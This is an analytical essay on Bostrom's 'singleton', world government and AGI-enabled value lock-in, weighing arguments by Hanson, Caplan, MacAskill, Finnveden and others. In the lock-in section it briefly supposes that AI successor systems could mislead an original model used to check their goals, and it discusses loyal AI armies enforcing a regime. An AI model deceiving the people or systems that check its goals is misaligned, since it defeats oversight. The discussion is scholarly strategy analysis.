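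Whether the nightwatchmen would form a singleton depends on whether any of them could defect, as with the copies that each controlled a data centre. If the builders had made defection impossible, the arrangement would have both of the powers Bostrom requires, including control over territory. Its unity would depend entirely on how reliably the builders had copied its goals into each machine, and nobody can yet guarantee the goals of even one such machine. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan unless there were strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code.

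It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact. This fits Bostrom's rule well, because a colony is no threat to others it can no longer affect.

### Drifting languages

Any plan that relies on later messages needs recipients who can read them. Human languages usually take several centuries to a couple of thousand years to become mutually unintelligible. The settlement of the Pacific gives some idea of how language changes among scattered colonies. When James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769, his Tahitian-speaking navigator Tupaia could talk to the Māori, whose ancestors had arrived from eastern Polynesia some five hundred years earlier. Latin had changed more by 813, when bishops meeting at Tours told priests in Charlemagne's empire to put their sermons into the everyday Romance or German that people understood.

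A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away. Its passengers' descendants might have trouble understanding the first message from Earth, because their language and the sender's would both have changed. Regular broadcasts might slow the change, but the descendants would only be listening to old recordings, without having to make themselves understood on Earth.

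Digital colonists could more easily keep understanding one another. They could copy records without error, keep a dictionary for every century, and train translation software on each stage of the language. They might never change how they spoke at all. A technically advanced civilisation therefore seems unlikely to break up because its members could no longer understand each other's messages.

People can change how they apply a text even when its wording stays the same. The American ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has had the same wording since 1791, but the Supreme Court didn't decide until 2005 that it forbids executing people for crimes they committed as children. That change took place in one country, whose judges could all read one another's opinions. Colonies with no contact could keep identical texts and still end up with different laws, unless they also kept the minds that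 interpreted those texts from changing.

### Staying at home

A civilisation that values its unity could avoid all this by not expanding. Radio reaches Neptune in about four hours, so a government of the Solar System would face much shorter delays than the British Empire did, and it could use ordinary languages and institutions. Hanson argued in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that descendants who value what their world government does for them may be strongly tempted to ban colonisation beyond some manageable distance. They would be at a great disadvantage if they met a civilisation that had kept expanding, but that meeting might be a billion years away, and more immediate concerns could easily outweigh it.

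In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson treats an entrenched world government as the most likely reason that humanity would never spread to the stars. He considers four outcomes: colonists leave freely, a catastrophe permanently ends advanced life on Earth, colonists leave under permanent constraints, or an entrenched world government stops them from leaving. He fears the last most, because a government with no technology left to invent would not need to be flexible to stay in power.

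One reader replied that none of the outcomes that prevent expansion seems able to last for the half a billion years that Earth can still support advanced life. This is a strong reply, since a ban fails if even one self-sufficient colony escapes. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, its chance of failing each year could be no more than about one in 700 million. Another reader couldn't see why anybody would make such an expensive and risky trip, given that people haven't even colonised the deep ocean. This lack of motive might make a ban easier to maintain, though small machines could travel with far fewer supplies than people and could tolerate a long journey.

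Hanson and Forethought disagree most sharply about the third outcome, colonists under permanent constraints, which is roughly what the nightwatchmen are supposed to produce. Hanson thinks this is unlikely because it seems "crazy hard", while Forethought thinks that AI systems with provably limited powers will probably be possible eventually. If Hanson is right, a civilisation that wants to remain a singleton has a strong reason not to send out colonists.

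## What a singleton could fix in place, and for how long

A world government that kept everyone on Earth for half a billion years would prevent the existence of all the people who might otherwise have lived around other stars. Neighbours and successors usually undo much of what an ordinary government does, but a singleton has no neighbours and might be able to prevent any successor. Bostrom saw this permanence as an opportunity as well as a danger, because he thought the long-term future could go badly wrong without anyone choosing that outcome.

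### Selection among minds that can copy themselves

The selection that crowds out hobbyists could also remove much else that people value. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that much of what people value, perhaps including consciousness, may not help a digital mind earn money or copy itself, so it could slowly disappear. Preventing this means changing what selection rewards, for example by taxing some ways of life and subsidising others. He concluded that only a globally coordinated power could do so, because the new rules have to cover everybody.

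Small differences in growth are enough to crowd a group out. Suppose workaholics and hobbyists start equally rich. Workaholics grow 10% richer each year, while hobbyists, who spend a little on music, grow 9% richer. After about 76 years the hobbyists are half as rich, and after 1,000 years they own about one part in 9,000 of the total. A yearly tax of half a percent of the workaholics' wealth, paid to the hobbyists, could keep both groups growing at 9.5%. But a colony of untaxed workaholics that began with 1% of this society's wealth would overtake it after about 1,000 years. If the rates were daily instead of yearly, which might be realistic for digital minds, the colony would overtake it in less than three years.

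Consciousness would be the most alarming loss. Uploads that rented outside modules for more and more of their thinking might end up with nothing conscious left inside them. Their economy could still produce discoveries and cities, with nobody there to enjoy them. But nobody knows whether unconscious systems can do everything that conscious ones can. If planning and learning well always come with consciousness, selection cannot remove it, though it might leave minds that feel little except eagerness to work.

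Art and humour are a harder case for Bostrom, because evolution produced them. One explanation is that they evolved as hard-to-fake signals of intelligence and health. Bostrom replied that digital minds could prove their quality more efficiently by letting others inspect them. He may be right, although companies that publish audited accounts still build expensive headquarters.

The argument also assumes that valuing something slows a mind down. But a patient music lover could work as hard as any workaholic, keep her love of music, and start playing once there was no room left to expand. Selection would then favour patience rather than indifference to music. If minds can check their copies for errors, selection will also have fewer variants to act on. Both points make it less likely that everything people value would vanish, though things could still go badly, because different founders would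 still compete and some would have ugly goals.

### Whether only a singleton could stop it

Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is one of his examples of such a change. Early farmers were often less healthy than foragers, but they could feed more people from the same land. Assadi thinks that a world government could in principle stop such pressures, as could strong coordination among several powers or technology that made defence much easier than attack. He finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of these.

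Strong coordination might mean a treaty that limited how fast digital minds could copy themselves and left everything else to its members. Those members would remain independent powers that could still race to build weapons, so they would not form a singleton under either of Bostrom's definitions. Bostrom's last step therefore seems too strong. He could widen the word "singleton" to cover any agreement that solves this one problem, but then the claim that only a singleton can solve it would be true almost by definition.

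The treaty's members would still have to notice a fast-growing defector and be willing to act while they were stronger than it. In the example with daily growth, they would have less than three years to do so. A single government would face the same deadline but could act without negotiations.

If defence were easy, the hobbyists could protect what they own. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink towards zero, but in the example their own wealth would keep growing by 9% a year. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether one cares about how much music there is or about what fraction of the universe is musical. Bostrom seems to care a good deal about the fraction, as do many people who think that resources in distant galaxies matter morally.

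A singleton would also have to decide what to reward. If it paid minds for every painting they produced, selection would favour minds that made bad paintings quickly. To control evolution, a singleton would therefore need a fairly exact idea of what is worth keeping, and a mistake in that idea would shape every later generation.

### When a singleton goes wrong

In the 2005 note, Bostrom accepts that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Competitors may overtake or invade a state with a ruinous economic system. Its people may leave, its engineers may pick up foreign inventions, and its reformers can point to a better-run country. People living under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, because there would be no independent state outside it.

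East Germany shows how much such checks can matter. Roughly three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more escaped that way, and the regime collapsed within months. It is less clear that seeing a freer society from the outside weakens a regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television in their own language, and in 2009 the political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that those who could were, if anything, more content with the regime than those who couldn't. They thought people watched mainly for entertainment and to escape from life under communism.

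Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it so that its people could still compare different ways of life. But these societies would survive only as long as the singleton tolerated them. Beijing promised Hong Kong a separate system for fifty years from 1997, but imposed its own security law there in 2020. Moving from one society to another would also give refugees little protection if the same police operated in both.

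### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), took some comfort from how short-lived the main totalitarian regimes were. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Both countries changed without being defeated by a foreign army, unlike Nazi Germany.

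In the chapter this post introduced, Caplan argued that leadership successions had been dangerous for these regimes because new leaders were often less committed than the old ones and could see that freer countries were richer. The leaders of a world regime would have no freer countries for comparison, and medicine that greatly extended life could make successions rare.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involved guesswork. In the chapter he also gave conditional estimates of 25% if the number of countries fell to one and 0.1% if it did not fall at all. His worry is therefore mainly about world government, and he thinks that people who want one as protection against global catastrophes could easily be preparing the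 way for something worse. His estimates are consistent only if the chance of the world having a single country is at most about one in five.

A regime has an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if its risk of collapse averages no more than about one in 1,400 a year. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. Caplan could reply, correctly, that its record tells us little about a regime without foreign rivals, but then he would have very little evidence for his own estimate.

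A lasting world tyranny might not kill everyone, but it could ruin humanity's prospects almost as thoroughly as extinction. The case for world government therefore depends on whether it would reduce the total risk of catastrophe, including tyranny. Suppose a divided world has a 20% chance of a permanent catastrophe, and a world government would cut this to 5% but bring Caplan's 25% chance of lasting tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as the other catastrophes, the total risk rises to about 30%. If it is half as bad, the total is equivalent to a 17.5% risk, slightly lower than the divided world's 20%. These numbers are invented, except for Caplan's 25%, but they show that the answer can depend on how bad lasting tyranny would be.

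A global regime with good enough surveillance could probably stop a popular revolution, so the historical cases relevant to the estimate are regimes that changed from within. The Soviet and Chinese examples suggest that dictatorships do not automatically become more extreme, even when they watch their people closely. Governments seem most likely to turn worse soon after a violent change of power, and less likely after a few generations of leaders. A world government formed by negotiation would therefore be less likely to turn worse than one formed by conquest.

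Isolated societies may be a closer comparison. The Tokugawa shoguns shut Japan off from most foreign contact in the 1630s and stayed in power until 1868. Their government fell fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand trade, which suggests that outside pressure helped end their rule. People living under a singleton could not count on such pressure. The most useful case to study would be a large modern democracy without neighbours, but there has never been one.

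A world government could be designed to address these fears, for example with complete openness or a right to secede. Such a design changes the case for having a world government only if the founders are likely to adopt it and the government would be worth having with it but not without it.

### Storing a goal for a million years

Caplan's regime would still have to find loyal people in every generation. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would remove this need. The paper is about lock-in, a state in which some values, rules or rulers become very hard to change for a very long time.

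A regime would first store its goals digitally, perhaps as an AI system trained to pursue them or as an upload of somebody who held them. It would keep copies in many distant places, compare them regularly and repair any that differed. AI systems with the same goals would then run the army and government offices, and stop anyone from tampering with the copies.

Storage is probably the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has an independent one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks. If the regime keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the digit comes out wrong about three times in a million. With nine copies, the error rate falls to about one in eight trillion. Engineers have much more efficient methods, but all of them rely on copies failing separately, and a fault in the checking software could corrupt every copy at once.

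Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such institutions could pursue almost any stored goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent opponent stopped them. They did not argue that this was likely.

A regime that preserves a goal must also make sure that its working AI systems still follow it. Today's neural networks don't keep their goals in a separate file that a regime could protect while the rest of the system learns, so training that teaches them new facts may also change what they pursue. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies. The knowledge in these copies would become increasingly out of date.

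MacAskill describes another method in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. The working systems keep learning, and the regime occasionally reloads the original model to check that their goals haven't changed. This assumes that somebody can make the original model loyal. Its successors would also know far more than it did, and they could mislead it about a world it had never seen. MacAskill adds that death has so far limited how long any set of values could last, because new generations replace the people who hold them, whereas digital beings need not die.

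Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he conceded that this kind of lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his main treatment of it, which relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, "pretty hand-wavy". The later *AGI and Lock-In* fills much of the gap on storage and enforcement, but has less on how one regime would gain control of everything.

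In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would fall by only about 18%. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. His view is more moderate than talk of trillions of years suggests, since it makes this century very important but leaves most of the uncertainty for later generations to resolve.

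### Whether a world power would decay

No human institution has lasted on anything like these scales. Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that lasting lock-in needs a power that keeps its values stable, takes over, and then imposes its will everywhere. Only Bostrom's scenario, in which one machine improves itself explosively, seemed to him even remotely able to produce such a power, and he doubts that scenario. He added that any ruler of Earth would probably face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years, so "forever" overstates how long lock-in could last.

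Hanson has also argued that large systems rot. Programmers add fixes to old software until every new change breaks something else and it is easier to start again. Firms and empires accumulate rules and vested interests in much the same way. This is manageable today because new firms and states replace the old ones, but there would be nothing ready to replace a singleton.

One reply to Hanson is that people cause much of the decay in organisations. Officials retire, forget why a rule exists, or start serving their own interests, and AI copies need not do any of these things. A regime could also restore an early version of its whole administration. This reply addresses Hanson's argument about people better than his argument about software, which ages even if no programmer dies. Restoring an early version would remove old patches, but that version would have been designed for an earlier world.

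Readers of Overcoming Bias disagreed about what decay would lead to. One expected a world government to seek stability, then stagnate while its leaders enriched themselves, until people revolted. Another pointed out that people would have nowhere to emigrate, especially if the government banned independent colonies. The two predictions are compatible if the revolt takes a very long time. A decaying firm loses its customers to competitors, but a singleton has no competitors, so it can survive doing nearly everything badly as long as it can still stop rebels.

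Better methods of government might prevent the decay but create another danger. Hanson has proposed futarchy, in which people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks it could make much larger organisations workable, perhaps even a world government. A reader worried that a worldwide futarchy would settle on comfort and safety and become "a competent optimizer for mediocrity". Once everyone wanted much the same things, correcting the policies would not restore the lost goals.

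Another reader asked Hanson why he feared misguided governments more than misguided superintelligent machines, since the machines would presumably adopt the best forms of government too. Hanson answered that many risks come from our descendants in general and few are specific to AI. That answer fits his argument about rot, which applies to any complex system, but doesn't explain why a system that could store its goals perfectly would drift as far as a human culture does.

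### Rulers, rules, values and words

The parts of a regime can last for very different lengths of time, though people who worry about lock-in often speak as if a regime lasted or fell as a whole. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, yet the country dropped the word "communism" from its constitution in 2009. Napoleon lost power for good in 1815, but much of his 1804 civil code is still French law. Bostrom calls a singleton perpetually stable if nobody could overthrow it, so such a singleton could still change its laws every year.

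Of the things a singleton could fix in place, the wording of its laws would be the easiest to preserve but would guarantee the least about how it later governed. Japan's 1947 constitution contains a pledge that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces. The government founded the Self-Defense Forces in 1954 without changing that text, and in 2014 it decided that the same text allowed them to help defend an ally. Many Japanese lawyers understood the text without difficulty and still disagreed with the government's 2014 reading.

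Old texts can be hard to apply even when nobody wants to change them. In 1916 a British court tried Roger Casement, who had sought German help for an Irish rising, under a treason law written in Norman French in 1351. His lawyer argued that the law did not cover what Casement had done abroad. The answer depended on how one divided up a clause with no clear punctuation, and the people who wrote it had been dead for five centuries, so nobody could ask them what they meant. Two judges examined the original manuscript. The court convicted Casement, and he was hanged.

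AI might let later generations ask a constitution's drafters what they meant. MacAskill compares this to Americans summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret their constitution, and having to accept the answers instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A regime could keep the AI system that first interpreted its constitution and consult it about every hard case. MacAskill therefore recognises that a text needs an interpreter to keep its meaning. He does not discuss what this implies for a common language, but it seems to follow that sharing a language with one's descendants would not be enough to bind them.

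His choice of ghosts also shows how hard it would be to fix a meaning. In 1791 Madison told Congress that the constitution did not allow a national bank, while Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one because he thought years of practice had settled the question. Anyone consulting the ghosts would need to choose between the two men, and then between the Madison of 1791 and the Madison of 1816. A regime that wanted one fixed meaning would have to preserve a single interpreter as it was at a particular moment.

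Even that would not fix everything in place. Suppose a constitution of 2050 forbids "killing a person", and in 2500 somebody wants to merge two uploads into one. The old interpreter has no settled view, so its answer may depend on whether the question describes the merger as a death or a marriage. Whoever writes the questions would then share the interpreter's power. A machine that ruled by its own goals instead of a text would avoid biased questions, but it would still have to decide what those goals meant in a world its makers had not imagined.

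### Singleton and lock-in are different things

A singleton may leave nearly everything open, and a world without one may still lose its ability to change course:

| | Options still open | Options locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A world government whose powers end unless its citizens renew them | A dictator with a permanently loyal AI army |
| Multipolar world | Rival states that can repeal their laws and treaties | Rival states whose machines enforce a treaty that neither can repeal |

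The last case is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call commitment technology. Two countries might restrict their automated armies so that neither could break an agreement, or leave enforcement to "treaty bots" that both could inspect. Such an agreement could bind them even after both regretted it. A country could also commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliation would hurt it too. Such countries would still be independent in most respects, but they could not reverse these commitments.

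Unrestrained competition can close options as well. If selection eliminated every mind that cared about music, nobody would be left to want it back. So refusing to build a singleton is not a safe way to keep the future open. Hanson notes that MacAskill wants enough central power to prevent evolution from determining which values survive. Whoever held that power might keep the choice of values open, or might settle it sooner than evolution would have.

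In *The Choice Transition* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D look at the same problem over a much longer history. Ten billion years ago, physics was enough to explain most of what was happening. By ten million years ago, the explanation also needed evolution, and by ten thousand years ago, it needed culture as well. Each of these forces acted without foresight of what would come after it. They define deliberate steering as acting on large-scale preferences with enough foresight to take later forces into account. If such steering became influential enough, it might remain so permanently, a change they call the Choice Transition.

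Deliberate steering doesn't require control over everything or a small ruling group. A federation could do it, and perhaps so could several powers that coordinated well. If the transition became permanent, somebody would always be able to choose the direction, and could change it often. This is less reassuring if everyone but a few officials has lost that ability.

Recent proposals are meant to secure the benefits of coordination without making it permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary and postponing decisions about who owns space. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards something good without having settled what that is. MacAskill compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed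 a way of making decisions and left most decisions to later generations.

He also prefers a coalition of democracies to one country, because any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian. If each of five members had an independent 10% chance, the chance that all five would become authoritarian would be one in 100,000, and the chance that at least three would is about 1%. But democracies often fail in waves, as they did in Europe between the wars, and members that shared one superintelligent system could all fail at once if someone corrupted it.

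A temporary arrangement also needs someone who can end it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months, and for about three centuries they gave up their powers on time. Other magistrates stayed in office during a dictatorship, and the dictator's soldiers were citizens who expected to go home. By 44 BC Julius Caesar had legions loyal to him personally and had become dictator for life. A government with a decisive strategic advantage would be in a position more like Caesar's than like the early dictators'.

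The same commitment technology could enforce an expiry date, with machines refusing orders from any government that stayed past it. Nobody could then postpone the date, even in an emergency that the founders would have thought justified a delay. Germany's 1949 constitution accepts a milder version of this tradeoff by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy. A singleton that wanted to keep its options open indefinitely would probably need a rule of this kind that nobody could repeal, and an interpreter who could be trusted to say when somebody was breaking it.
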